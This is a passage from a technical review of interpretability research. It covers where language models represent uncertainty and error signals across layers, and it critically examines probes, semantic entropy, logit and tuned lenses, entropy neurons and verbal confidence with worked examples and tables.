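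The probe may partly detect that the model is heading for an early answer. In most of the pairs, the wrong attempt goes on to state its answer sooner than the right one, and the probe scores 76 per cent on those pairs but 52 per cent on the rest. A separate language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens of text does about as well as the probe, so the signal can be found without the hidden states. The result hasn't carried over to GSM8K, where the probe ranks 53 per cent of the pairs correctly, or to a sibling model, where it ranks 57 per cent correctly. Both intervals include chance.

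Kazei adds a similar control for ordinary transformers. He compares each probe with four classifiers that use only information about the question: its words, simple properties such as its length, its subject, and whether it was meant to be easy, obscure or too recent. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best correctness probe beats the strongest of these classifiers by at most 3 percentage points, which is within the noise, and it does worse on obscure questions. The refusal probe still has a 7.4-point advantage. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the correctness probe beats the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two trivia datasets. Simple facts about the question can therefore explain much more of a probe's success in some models than in others.

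Probes at the last token of the prompt, which Cohen and colleagues use, also cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one when a model answers the same question twice, whatever baseline they are compared with. The hidden state at that position depends only on the prompt, so it is identical both times. Such a probe can at best estimate how likely the model is to fail on that question. Comparing the two attempts requires tokens that the model generates later.

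That quantity could still count as uncertainty. If a model's hidden states encode that a question is hard for that model, they contain information about the model itself, and a baseline that includes the number of proof steps may subtract some of it. A better test is whether the probe predicts errors more accurately than an outside observer can from the same text. Mrykhin and Malykh used the hidden states of one Qwen3 model to assess finished answers written by another. The largest model's hidden states usually gave the best assessments, even of answers that a smaller model had written. Much of what these probes read is therefore available without access to the model that made the mistake.

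The layer curves above compare answers across questions, so their peak past the middle could be where question difficulty is easiest to read. The looped-model study doesn't resolve this, because its probe combines layers 24, 36 and 47 from all four passes, and its 74 per cent can't be attributed to any one layer.

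## Do other kinds of uncertainty appear at the same depth?

Probes for wrong answers work best in layers past the middle of the model. Researchers have also measured four other kinds of uncertainty layer by layer: hedging words in the prompt, how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, disagreement among people who answered the same question, and missing evidence in a passage. Most of the scores are higher in the later layers. In at least one case, the way the researchers calculate the score could explain the rise.

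### Hedging words in the prompt

A text can express uncertainty by using "might" instead of "must". Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, measured how much this difference changes a model's hidden states. Despite the title, their dataset consists of claims from a collection of persuasive arguments, and the printed examples are about online privacy and AI-generated content. They blanked out a modal verb in each claim and offered two replacements, such as "A) must" and "B) might". This gave 3,114 pairs of prompts, identical except that one ends with the answer A and the other with the answer B.

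Their score, Model Sensitivity to Uncertainty (MSU), is the average distance between the two hidden states at the last token:

$$\mathrm{MSU}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert h_i^{(\ell,\,\text{certain})} - h_i^{(\ell,\,\text{uncertain})}\big\rVert_2$$

In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the MSU rises from 2.67 at layer 0 to 31.96 at layer 15, the last layer. It also rises with depth in two Qwen models of about half a billion parameters. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the later layers increasingly encode and amplify hedging.

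However, the design doesn't isolate hedging. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the final letter, and the score compares the hidden states at that letter. In the printed examples, "A" is always the confident option, so the score also includes any difference between the states for "A" and "B". The distance would be above zero even if the options were "red" and "blue". A control with neutral options would show how much of the MSU comes from the letters alone, but Sridhar and colleagues don't report one.

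The same problem affects their plots, which use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the data vary most. The two kinds of prompt form separate clusters, which swap sides in some later layers. The paper suggests that this swap reflects a deeper semantic reorganisation. But the sign of each direction is arbitrary, so two plots fitted separately can be mirror images for reasons unrelated to the model.

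### Raw distances and the length of hidden states

The MSU formula also has no correction for the length of the hidden states. If two vectors have the same length r and the angle between them is θ, their distance is

$$d = 2r\sin(\theta/2)$$

Doubling the length of both vectors doubles the distance between them without changing the angle. Treating the vectors as equal in length is a reasonable approximation here, because *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found in seven models that hidden states at a given layer differ little in length from prompt to prompt.

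The lengths do change between layers, because each block adds its update to the residual stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses a simple calculation to explain why they grow. If n blocks add independent updates of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is n, so its length is about √n. A later block then needs an update of about that size to have much effect, so the updates tend to grow too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites observations that the length grows exponentially with depth in several models.

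*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) and *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured the growth in six models, over ranges of layers that differ:

| Model | Growth in length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 times | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 times | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 times | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| GPT-J | 3.1 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
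| Llama | 8.8 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Pythia | 3.7 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |

The MSU in Llama-3.2-1B grows 12-fold over 15 steps, or about 18 per cent per layer. The average growth in length per layer in *Intrinsic Structure* is 11 per cent for GPT-2 small, 8 per cent for Gemma and 33 per cent for Qwen, so 18 per cent is not unusual. Suppose that the two hidden states in a pair always lie 11.5 degrees apart, start with a length of 13.35 and grow by 18 per cent per layer:

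| Layer | Length of each hidden state | Angle | Distance | Distance divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.35 | 11.5° | 2.7 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 30.5 | 11.5° | 6.1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 69.9 | 11.5° | 14.0 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 159.9 | 11.5° | 32.0 | 0.20 |

The distance column shows the same rise as the published results, even though this imaginary model is no more sensitive to hedging at layer 15 than at layer 0. The lengths are invented, so the example shows only that growth in length alone could produce the rise.

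Steady growth of 18 per cent would give a mean MSU of about 12.2 over the 16 layers, but Sridhar and colleagues report 9.4, which suggests that the real curve stays lower for longer and climbs more steeply at the end. Hidden-state lengths can have this shape too. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) found that they rise gradually in GPT-2 and a Llama model, with a large jump in the last block.

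This growth has little effect on the model's computation. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) explains that each attention part and MLP takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input. Doubling both hidden states would therefore double the MSU but leave the input to the next block essentially unchanged. Dividing the distance by the average length at the same layer would correct for the growth.

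Comparisons between models need the same correction, because hidden states can differ in length between models for reasons unrelated to sensitivity. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports final-layer lengths of about 140 for Llama-3.1-8B and 300 to 330 for Qwen2.5-7B. Sridhar and colleagues call Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat the most sensitive of their models because its average MSU is 17.0, against 11.5 for the other Qwen model and 9.4 for Llama, but those gaps may partly reflect differences in length.

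Linear probes mostly avoid the problem. If every hidden state at a layer becomes ten times longer, a probe can use weights a tenth as large and rank the prompts exactly as before. The scale affects the result only if training penalizes large weights, as it does in many logistic regressions.

### Spread over meanings

Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's sampled answers after grouping them by meaning, as in the bat-and-ball example. If n_k of the N answers fall into group k, it is

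$$H = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\ln\frac{n_k}{N}$$

Yin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *KA2L*, give an example in which a model had to name the country where the ice cream brand Häagen-Dazs originated. Ten samples gave Poland four times, the United States twice, some form of "Scandinavia" twice, and Belgium and Jamaica once each. The entropy is 1.47, on a scale from 0 for ten answers that agree to 2.30 for ten different ones. (The right answer is the United States.)

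Sampling five to ten answers per question takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, therefore trained probes to predict the entropy from a single hidden state. They sampled ten answers per question, labelled each question's entropy as high or low, and fitted a logistic regression to these labels at every layer. They used hidden states from the last token of the prompt and from the end of the answer. The models ranged from Phi-3 Mini to Llama-2-70B, and the questions came from four datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biomedicine and web searches.

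These labels require no answer key, so researchers can produce them for any set of questions. Kossen and colleagues found that hidden states carry information about semantic entropy across layers and at both positions, including the one before the model has written anything. Their probes also transferred to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness.

Yin and colleagues use a similar probe to find questions that a model can't yet answer reliably, in order to train it on those. For nine models and three datasets, they trained a separate small neural network on the hidden state at each layer. Performance generally improves with depth. It rises steadily in Llama-3.1-8B, while in Phi-3.5-mini it levels off earlier. The table gives the best layers, with the normalised depth in brackets:

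| Model | Layers | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (web searches) | MedMCQA (medical exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28 | 28 (1.00) | 28 (1.00) | 28 (1.00) |
| GLM-4-9B | 40 | 38 (0.95) | 38 (0.95) | 24 (0.60) |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 31 (0.97) | 30 (0.94) | 30 (0.94) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 (0.97) | 32 (1.00) | 31 (0.97) |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 32 | 31 (0.97) | 31 (0.97) | 30 (0.94) |
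| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 32 | 31 (0.97) | 31 (0.97) | 31 (0.97) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 32 | 32 (1.00) | 32 (1.00) | 32 (1.00) |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 32 | 32 (1.00) | 26 (0.81) | 19 (0.59) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 22 (0.79) | 19 (0.68) | 28 (1.00) |

In 22 of the 27 cases, the best layer is in the last tenth of the stack. For Phi, the last layer is the best on every dataset even though the curve flattens earlier, so the exact peak is not very informative. Yin and colleagues also picked each best layer by its score on the test set, which tends to make that score slightly too high and can leave the choice between near-equal layers to luck.

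These peaks are much later than the ones for correctness, which Cohen and colleagues found at layers 17 and 18 in the base versions of Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-3.1-8B. Yin and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions, but that probably doesn't explain the difference in depth, because tuning moved the correctness peak earlier. The type of probe might contribute. On TriviaQA, the neural network probes reach an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91, and linear semantic entropy probes reach 0.78 to 0.88. But a neural network can compute more of the answer itself, which would presumably help in the early layers too.

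The way questions are labelled is a more likely explanation. Yin and colleagues label a question as unknown if its entropy is above a threshold. They choose the threshold that minimises the squared difference between the entropies and the resulting labels of 0 or 1. Entropies above 0.5 are closer to 1 than to 0, so the best threshold is about 0.5 on any dataset. If eight of ten answers agree and the other two share a different meaning, the entropy is 0.5004, so a question counts as known only if about nine of ten answers agree.

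For short answers, such near-unanimity usually means that a single first token has most of the probability. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* leaves out the final layers on the expectation that the last token's hidden state there points mostly towards the upcoming answer token. A probe on a late layer may therefore perform well by measuring how dominant that token is. Kazei's refusal probe, which improves all the way to the last block, is consistent with this explanation. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on the semantic entropy probes, and the earlier peaks in the two Qwen chat models suggest that it is incomplete.

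### Disagreement among people

In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) asked whether models are uncertain about the same questions as people. They tested 30 Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned. For the layer-by-layer analysis, they used 421 four-option general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered in an earlier study.

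The human data provide two measures of uncertainty. The entropy of the answers measures how much people disagreed over the four options. Cognitive scientists usually interpret the average response time as a sign of how uncertain a typical individual was. At each layer, a linear regression predicts one of these measures from the hidden state at the last token of the multiple-choice prompt. Its score is the correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out questions.

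The correlation with human entropy tends to increase with depth, while the correlation with response time stays fairly flat. The entropy correlation becomes the stronger of the two around the middle layers. Moore and colleagues conclude that models represent group uncertainty differently from individual uncertainty, and that alignment with the group is stronger and appears in later layers.

The curves support a difference between the two measurements, but the data don't establish that it reflects a distinction between groups and individuals. Response time also depends on how long people take to read a question, and a model could encode question length in its early layers. Response times may also be noisier, and noise in the target shrinks the correlation at every layer by roughly the same factor, which makes any rise look flatter.

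Human entropy is a property of the question, so a probe could predict it from a hidden state that contains nothing about the model's own uncertainty. For example, questions about obscure subjects probably divide people more than questions about famous ones. Moore and colleagues compare their probes with the models' output probabilities, but not with a predictor that uses only the words of the question. Kazei used that control for correctness.

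In Gemma 2 9B, the best probe reaches a correlation of about 0.6 with human entropy, while the best output-based measure reaches 0.32. The researchers fitted the probe to the human answers, whereas the output measures are fixed formulas, such as the entropy of the next-token probabilities. The two figures also seem to use different kinds of correlation (Pearson for the probe and Spearman, which uses only ranks, for the output). The gap therefore doesn't show that the hidden states contain nearly twice as much human-like uncertainty as the output.

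With 421 questions, the standard error of a correlation of 0.6 is about 0.03, and each regression has a few thousand coefficients but only about 379 training questions. So the broad rise across many models is more convincing than the best layer in any one model.

### Missing evidence

The answer to a question can also be uncertain because the accompanying passage doesn't contain it. *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) studied this in BERT, an older type of transformer that reads a whole text at once. In these experiments, BERT classified whether a passage contained the answer to a question, instead of generating the answer.

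They measure uncertainty with dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero. Developers normally use dropout only in training. If it stays on afterwards, repeated runs on the same text give slightly different outputs, and the variance of these outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty. For an output ŷ and the hidden state h before the last block, the variance has two parts:

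$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid h)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid h]\big)$$

The first part comes from noise added after h, and the second from variation that is already in h. Splitting the second part again at the previous layer, and so on down to the embedding, gives each layer a contribution. Hossain and colleagues divide these contributions by their sum to get percentages, and report them for one unanswerable and one answerable question:

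| Part of the network | Unanswerable, share per layer | Answerable, share per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Layers 1–4 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Layers 5–8 | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Layers 9–11 | 12.5% | 12.6% |
| Layer 12 | 2.1% | 2.3% |

The percentages add up to about 100 only if each is the share of a single layer, so for the unanswerable question, layers 9 to 11 together account for 37.5 per cent of the variance. Hossain and colleagues interpret the large late shares as unresolved ambiguity for the unanswerable question and as confident reasoning for the answerable one. But the shares for the two questions never differ by more than 0.2 percentage points, so they don't support different interpretations. The paper describes the two cases as illustrations and the shares as diagnostic, not causal.

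A variance share measures how much the output varies for one text because of noise that researchers add at one layer. A probe compares many texts and tests whether their hidden states differ according to a label. A layer can therefore have a large share without containing any readable information about answerability. Conversely, in the ten-block toy model of the first section, a probe can still read the signal on coordinate a after block 6, although noise on that coordinate would not affect the output.

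The shares also depend on the amount of noise. Hossain and colleagues use dropout rates of 0.1 for embeddings, 0.2 for attention and 0.3 for feed-forward layers, so the small share of the embedding is partly a result of their settings. Converting the contributions to percentages also removes the total. If one question has an output variance of 0.01 and another 0.10, their shares can be identical even though the second is ten times as uncertain by this measure. The study therefore can't locate missing evidence at a particular depth. (A later section discusses sparse autoencoder features for answerability.)

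### One uncertainty or several?

Only the semantic entropy and human disagreement studies give probe curves that are reasonably comparable to those for correctness. In both, probes on later layers do better. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer for semantic entropy is 31 or 32, while Cohen and colleagues found that the best layer for correctness is 18, a gap of about 0.4 in normalised depth. Differences between the studies may explain some of this gap, but in Kazei's experiment, changing only the label produced a gap just as large. Any claim about the layer where a model represents uncertainty therefore needs to name the label.

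Peaks at different layers don't prove that a model has several separate uncertainty signals. Hard questions lead to more errors, more varied answers and more disagreement among people, so a single signal for difficulty could help probes predict all three. The semantic entropy probe could combine that signal with information about the next token that becomes readable only in later layers, and would then peak later. Orthogonal probe directions, like those that Cohen and colleagues found for different datasets, wouldn't prove that the signals are separate either. Telling these possibilities apart would require training probes for several labels on the same questions, model and token position, and testing whether each adds predictive information to the others.

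The labels differ most clearly when a model is confidently wrong. If it gives the same false answer in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is 0 and Yin and colleagues would label the question as known, while a correctness probe would have to flag the answer as an error. Moving a semantic entropy probe to a better layer wouldn't help it catch these errors, because it is trained to score such answers as certain.

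## When does the model's prediction become confident, and which layers set that confidence?

Probes for semantic entropy may peak late because a single next token becomes dominant only near the final layer. Researchers can study this more directly by converting the hidden state after each layer into a next-token prediction and tracking the probabilities across layers. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen answer jumps at similar layers whether that answer is right or wrong, but its final value is lower for wrong answers. Other experiments suggest that the last layers can still adjust this confidence, and that the confidence a model states in words depends on information in the middle layers at a token after the answer.

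### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and its output matrix W_U to the hidden state after an earlier layer. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

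The logit lens works only if the earlier layer stores its prediction along the same directions as the last one. Suppose a model has two possible answers, and its output matrix reads "Paris" from the first coordinate and "Rome" from the second. A middle layer stores "Paris" as (0, 3), and a later block turns this into (3, 0). Without normalisation, the logit lens gives "Rome" a probability of 0.95 in the middle layer and "Paris" a probability of 0.95 at the end. The prediction seems to flip, although both layers store "Paris".

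According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the logit lens works near the output but often fails in earlier layers because the model hasn't yet rotated its representations into output coordinates. Its readouts also favour certain tokens and are unreliable in early layers, and the method fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, according to earlier work reviewed in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). A late rise in confidence under the lens can therefore mark the layer where a model converts its answer into output coordinates, which may come well after the layer where it found the answer.

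The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ, but not the model, to make p^(ℓ) as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In the example, the trained A_ℓ would swap the two coordinates, and the lens would give "Paris" at both layers.

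However, this training also makes the tuned lens a kind of probe for the model's final output. It can use anything in the hidden state that helps predict that output, including information that later blocks have yet to turn into an answer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) notes that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate results for this reason. A confident prediction at layer 12 therefore shows that the final answer is predictable from that layer, but not that the model has already computed it.

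### Newer lenses

In 2026, researchers introduced readouts that don't train a correction. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how small changes to a hidden state affect the last layer. For each layer, their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average derivative

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

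over a thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. It then replaces the remaining layers with this single matrix:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a token scores high if the hidden state tends to make the model produce it now or later. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five, the J-lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

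The J-lens therefore isn't a direct measure of confidence in the next token. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and in the final few layers they switch to the predicted next token. Barez and colleagues put its useful range at about 38 to 92 per cent of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The R-lens computes the derivatives differently but leaves the model's forward computation unchanged. According to the documentation of *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, it treats the divisor in each normalisation step and the sigmoid factor in the MLP's activation function as constants, and it halves the derivative through the product of the MLP's two branches. Liang and colleagues describe the resulting map as more faithful at early layers, so a concept may appear earlier with the R-lens than with the J-lens because the R-lens gives a better readout of the same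 hidden states.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, use the J-lens to build directions for uncertainty without any labelled answers. They take four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, incomplete information, conflicting evidence and a general category. For each kind, they collect words that express uncertainty and words that express certainty, and translate both sets into directions at one layer. The difference between the two average directions, scaled to length 1, gives one axis:

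$$b_c = \mathrm{norm}\big(\mu_c^{\text{uncertain}} - \mu_c^{\text{certain}}\big)$$

Braun and colleagues make the four axes perpendicular and project the hidden state onto them at every token of the model's reasoning, which shows where each kind of uncertainty rises and falls. They score the whole reasoning by measuring the alignment with the axes at the token that ends it and multiplying this by the average entropy of the next-token predictions. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, this score outperforms established baselines, even after controlling for the length of the reasoning. Moving hidden states along the axes can make a model hesitate even on simple questions, so the axes affect its behaviour.

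This maps uncertainty across tokens and doesn't locate it at a particular layer. The final score also includes the entropy of the output, so its success doesn't show how much the hidden states contribute. The alignment measure keeps only the proportions of the four projections, so a state with projections of 0.001 on every axis scores the same as one with projections of 0.2, although the second points towards uncertainty much more strongly.

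### The layer at which an answer takes the lead

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens to compare right and wrong answers. They tested five models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters on 11 datasets of questions with fixed answer options. At each layer, they converted the logits of only the option labels, such as A to D, into probabilities. They then averaged the probability of the model's final choice, separately for questions it got right and questions it got wrong.

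In all five models, this probability stays low at first, then rises abruptly and stays high. The two curves rise at the same layers, but the curve for wrong answers is lower after the rise. Both curves are averages over questions, and they would have risen gradually if individual questions had jumped at widely different layers.

Kim and colleagues also measured the prediction depth of each question, the layer from which the top option no longer changes. If the top option after each of eight layers is C, C, A, B, A, B, B, B, the prediction depth is 6. They found that the distributions of prediction depth for right and wrong answers have similar peaks, and concluded that models settle on an answer at layers "largely independent" of uncertainty.

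The correlations are somewhat stronger than this suggests. Kim and colleagues correlated wrongness with prediction depth for each model and dataset, including several versions of some datasets. They write that 80 per cent of the correlations are below 0.3 and 97 per cent are above zero, but in their table, 58 of the 85 values (68 per cent) are below 0.3 and 81 (95 per cent) are above zero. The median is 0.25. If right and wrong answers were equally common and their depths followed normal curves with the same spread, a correlation of 0.25 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64. That would make prediction depth a weak detector of wrong answers, though Bu and colleagues' best single-component scores on Gemma were not much better. Wrong answers tend to settle slightly later than right ones, though the two distributions of depth overlap heavily.

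A probe can work well even if the probability jumps at the same layer for every question. Suppose that block 7 always writes the answer, giving the chosen option a logit of 4 when the model has strong evidence and 1 when the evidence is weak, while the other three options stay at 0. The probability then jumps at layer 7 in both cases, to 0.95 with strong evidence and 0.48 with weak evidence. If an earlier block has written the strength of the evidence to a coordinate that the output matrix multiplies by zero, a probe could read it before the jump. This is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' finding that correctness probes work best at layers 17 and 18 of 32, since a correctness signal can affect how confident the model becomes without changing the layer at which it becomes confident.

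The aligned curves are limited evidence for two reasons. First, Kim and colleagues treat every wrong answer as uncertain, but some wrong answers are confident and some right ones are lucky guesses, so the two groups are more alike than truly certain and uncertain answers would be. Second, the model has to answer with a letter, so the jump might partly reflect matching the answer to its letter. That step could happen at a fixed depth even if the model finds the answer earlier on some questions than on others.

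### Do more competent models differ?

Kim and colleagues suggest that more competent models may adapt their processing to uncertainty. For each model, they compared the difference in prediction depth between wrong and right answers with Cohen's kappa, which is accuracy adjusted for guessing, across datasets. The difference grows with kappa in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The trend narrowly misses significance in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (p = 0.06) and is not significant in the two larger models, Vicuna-13B and Mistral-Nemo. This evidence compares datasets on which the same model does better or worse, rather than more and less competent models.

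The trend could also arise without any adaptation. Suppose that a model always settles at layer 18 on questions it can answer and at layer 22 on questions where it guesses among four options. A quarter of its guesses are right, so the group of right answers is a mixture:

| Questions the model can answer | Accuracy | Kappa | Average depth, right answers | Average depth, wrong answers | Difference |
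|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.2 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.5 | 18.8 | 22.0 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 85% | 0.8 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.8 |

The difference grows with kappa only because fewer of the right answers are guesses. To show that competence changes the processing itself, researchers would have to separate known answers from lucky guesses, for example by asking each question several times with the options in a different order each time.

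### Confidence just before the last layer

The lower curve for wrong answers suggests that confidence under a lens could predict errors before the model finishes its computation. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, tested this with the plain logit lens. Their confidence score measures how well the normalised hidden state z lines up with the weights w of whichever token is in the lead at that layer:

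$$g(z) = \frac{(w \cdot z)^2}{\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

(They call this the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is exact only if w has length 1.) The table shows the AUROC at each model's last three layers for predicting whether its eventual answer is right. CSQA and StrategyQA test common sense, and GSM8K and AQuA contain maths problems. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Questions | Llama-3.2-1B, layers 13 / 14 / 15 | Qwen2.5-3B, layers 33 / 34 / 35 | Qwen2.5-14B, layers 45 / 46 / 47 |
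|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.653 / 0.692 / 0.749 | 0.659 / 0.753 / 0.754 | 0.628 / 0.743 / 0.712 |
| CSQA | 0.553 / 0.565 / 0.608 | 0.576 / 0.589 / 0.628 | 0.655 / 0.687 / 0.691 |
| StrategyQA | 0.516 / 0.508 / 0.523 | 0.571 / 0.552 / 0.613 | 0.677 / 0.737 / 0.746 |
| AQuA | 0.538 / 0.529 / 0.503 | 0.623 / 0.696 / 0.765 | 0.629 / 0.779 / 0.756 |

The last layer gives the best score in nine of the twelve cases. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the second-to-last layer scores about as well. For Llama, the scores on StrategyQA and AQuA are close to chance at all three layers. The earliest of the three layers is at 88 per cent of the depth in Llama and 94 to 96 per cent in the Qwen models, so these scores support a signal one or two layers before the end, whereas Liu and colleagues write that it emerges "well before the final layer".

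The paper then uses the score to steer the model. While the model generates each token, the method (USteer) finds the direction in which g rises fastest at each of the chosen layers and moves the hidden state a fixed distance along it. This strengthens the token that is already in the lead. The main experiments steer the last three intermediate layers of Llama and the last eight of Qwen2.5-3B, and always pick the most likely next token instead of sampling:

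| Model | CSQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy | 50.9% → 54.1% | 58.5% → 63.3% | 34.2% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 39.4% |
| Extra right answers | 38 of 1,221 | 11 of 229 | 27 of 1,319 | 4 of 254 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy | 77.7% → 79.2% | 68.6% → 70.7% | 79.9% → 81.0% | 54.7% → 55.1% |
| Extra right answers | 18 of 1,221 | 5 of 229 | 14 of 1,319 | 1 of 254 |

All eight changes are improvements, but most are small, and in Qwen3-32B they are at most half a percentage point. The 95 per cent intervals are about ±2 to 3 percentage points for the larger datasets and ±6 for the smaller ones, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't claim statistical significance. A paired test would be more sensitive, since the steered and unsteered models answer the same questions.

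Steering improves Llama's accuracy on CSQA at every sampling temperature tested. At a temperature of 0.2, accuracy rises from 50.4 to 53.6 per cent over five runs. Steering also makes the model pick its most likely token more often, but reduced randomness can't fully explain the improvement, because the unsteered model gets only 50.9 per cent with no randomness at all.

The gains come mostly from cases where the model is uncertain. Llama's accuracy rises by 14.4 points on the 5 per cent of questions where it is least confident, compared with 2.6 points overall. When the model is confidently wrong, strengthening the leading token can make the mistake worse.

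The experiment says little about which layers are best for steering. On StrategyQA, Qwen2.5-3B scores 68.56 per cent without steering, 69.00 per cent with steering in the lower third of the stack, and 69.43 per cent in both the middle and the upper third. With 229 questions, these differences amount to one or two extra right answers. (Later sections cover the suppression of sparse autoencoder features in late layers and steering between rival features.)

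### Entropy neurons

A model can also change its confidence without changing which token it ranks first. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the final MLP that do this through the last normalisation step.

These neurons write mainly to directions that the output matrix almost ignores. Let u be the hidden state without their contribution n, so that W_U n is close to zero. The normalisation divides the hidden state by its overall size s, and the logits become

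$$W_U\,\frac{u+n}{s(u+n)} \approx \frac{W_U\,u}{s(u+n)}$$

The contribution n disappears from the numerator but still increases the divisor. This shrinks all logits by the same factor, just as raising the sampling temperature would.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, with an entropy of 0.64 bits. If the entropy neurons double the size of the hidden state, the logits become 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy rises to 1.20 bits, while the order of the tokens stays the same. If n is perpendicular to u, it must be about 1.7 times as long as u to double the size of the hidden state.

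Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which shift the predicted probabilities towards or away from each token's overall frequency. They interpret entropy neurons as a hedge that lowers the model's confidence to limit the loss on wrong predictions.

The answer and the confidence in it can therefore be set in different places. A logit lens applied before the final MLP misses any rescaling that happens there, so it may rank the tokens correctly but get their probabilities wrong. This could also help explain why Liu and colleagues' score usually works best at the last layer, but they didn't test this explanation.

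Later results are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it directly. Liang and colleagues found that adding the part of the hidden state that the output matrix barely uses did little to improve a correctness probe that already had the rest. This would be expected if the model had already used that part to adjust its output confidence. The 2024 study did not determine where the information that drives these neurons comes from, and a later study of stated confidence examined earlier layers.

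### Confidence that the model puts into words

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied when a model forms the confidence that it outputs on request. Their main experiments use trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contains a question, the model's own earlier answer and a line break, followed by a request for one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ends with a colon, after which the model outputs its level.

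The model could compute its confidence at the final colon by attending to the question and the answer. Or it could assess the answer earlier, at the line break, and retrieve that assessment later. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the hidden state at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

In the first test, the researchers computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average hidden state of 25 low-confidence cases from that of 25 high-confidence cases. All 50 answers were right, so the direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the direction at the line break raises the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowers that confidence. The effect there is strongest at layers 21 to 25 (normalised depth 0.35 to 0.42, counting layers from 0). At the final colon, the effect is strongest at layers 30 to 35 (0.50 to 0.58). Steering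 has no effect at the token just after the line break or at the colon before the answer, where the model starts to produce the answer.

Three further experiments intervene on whole hidden states:

- In activation patching, the researchers replace the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages, which drops the stated confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original state at the line break brings back part of the confidence, most of all at layer 25. Restoring it at the final colon works almost completely, but only after layer 30.
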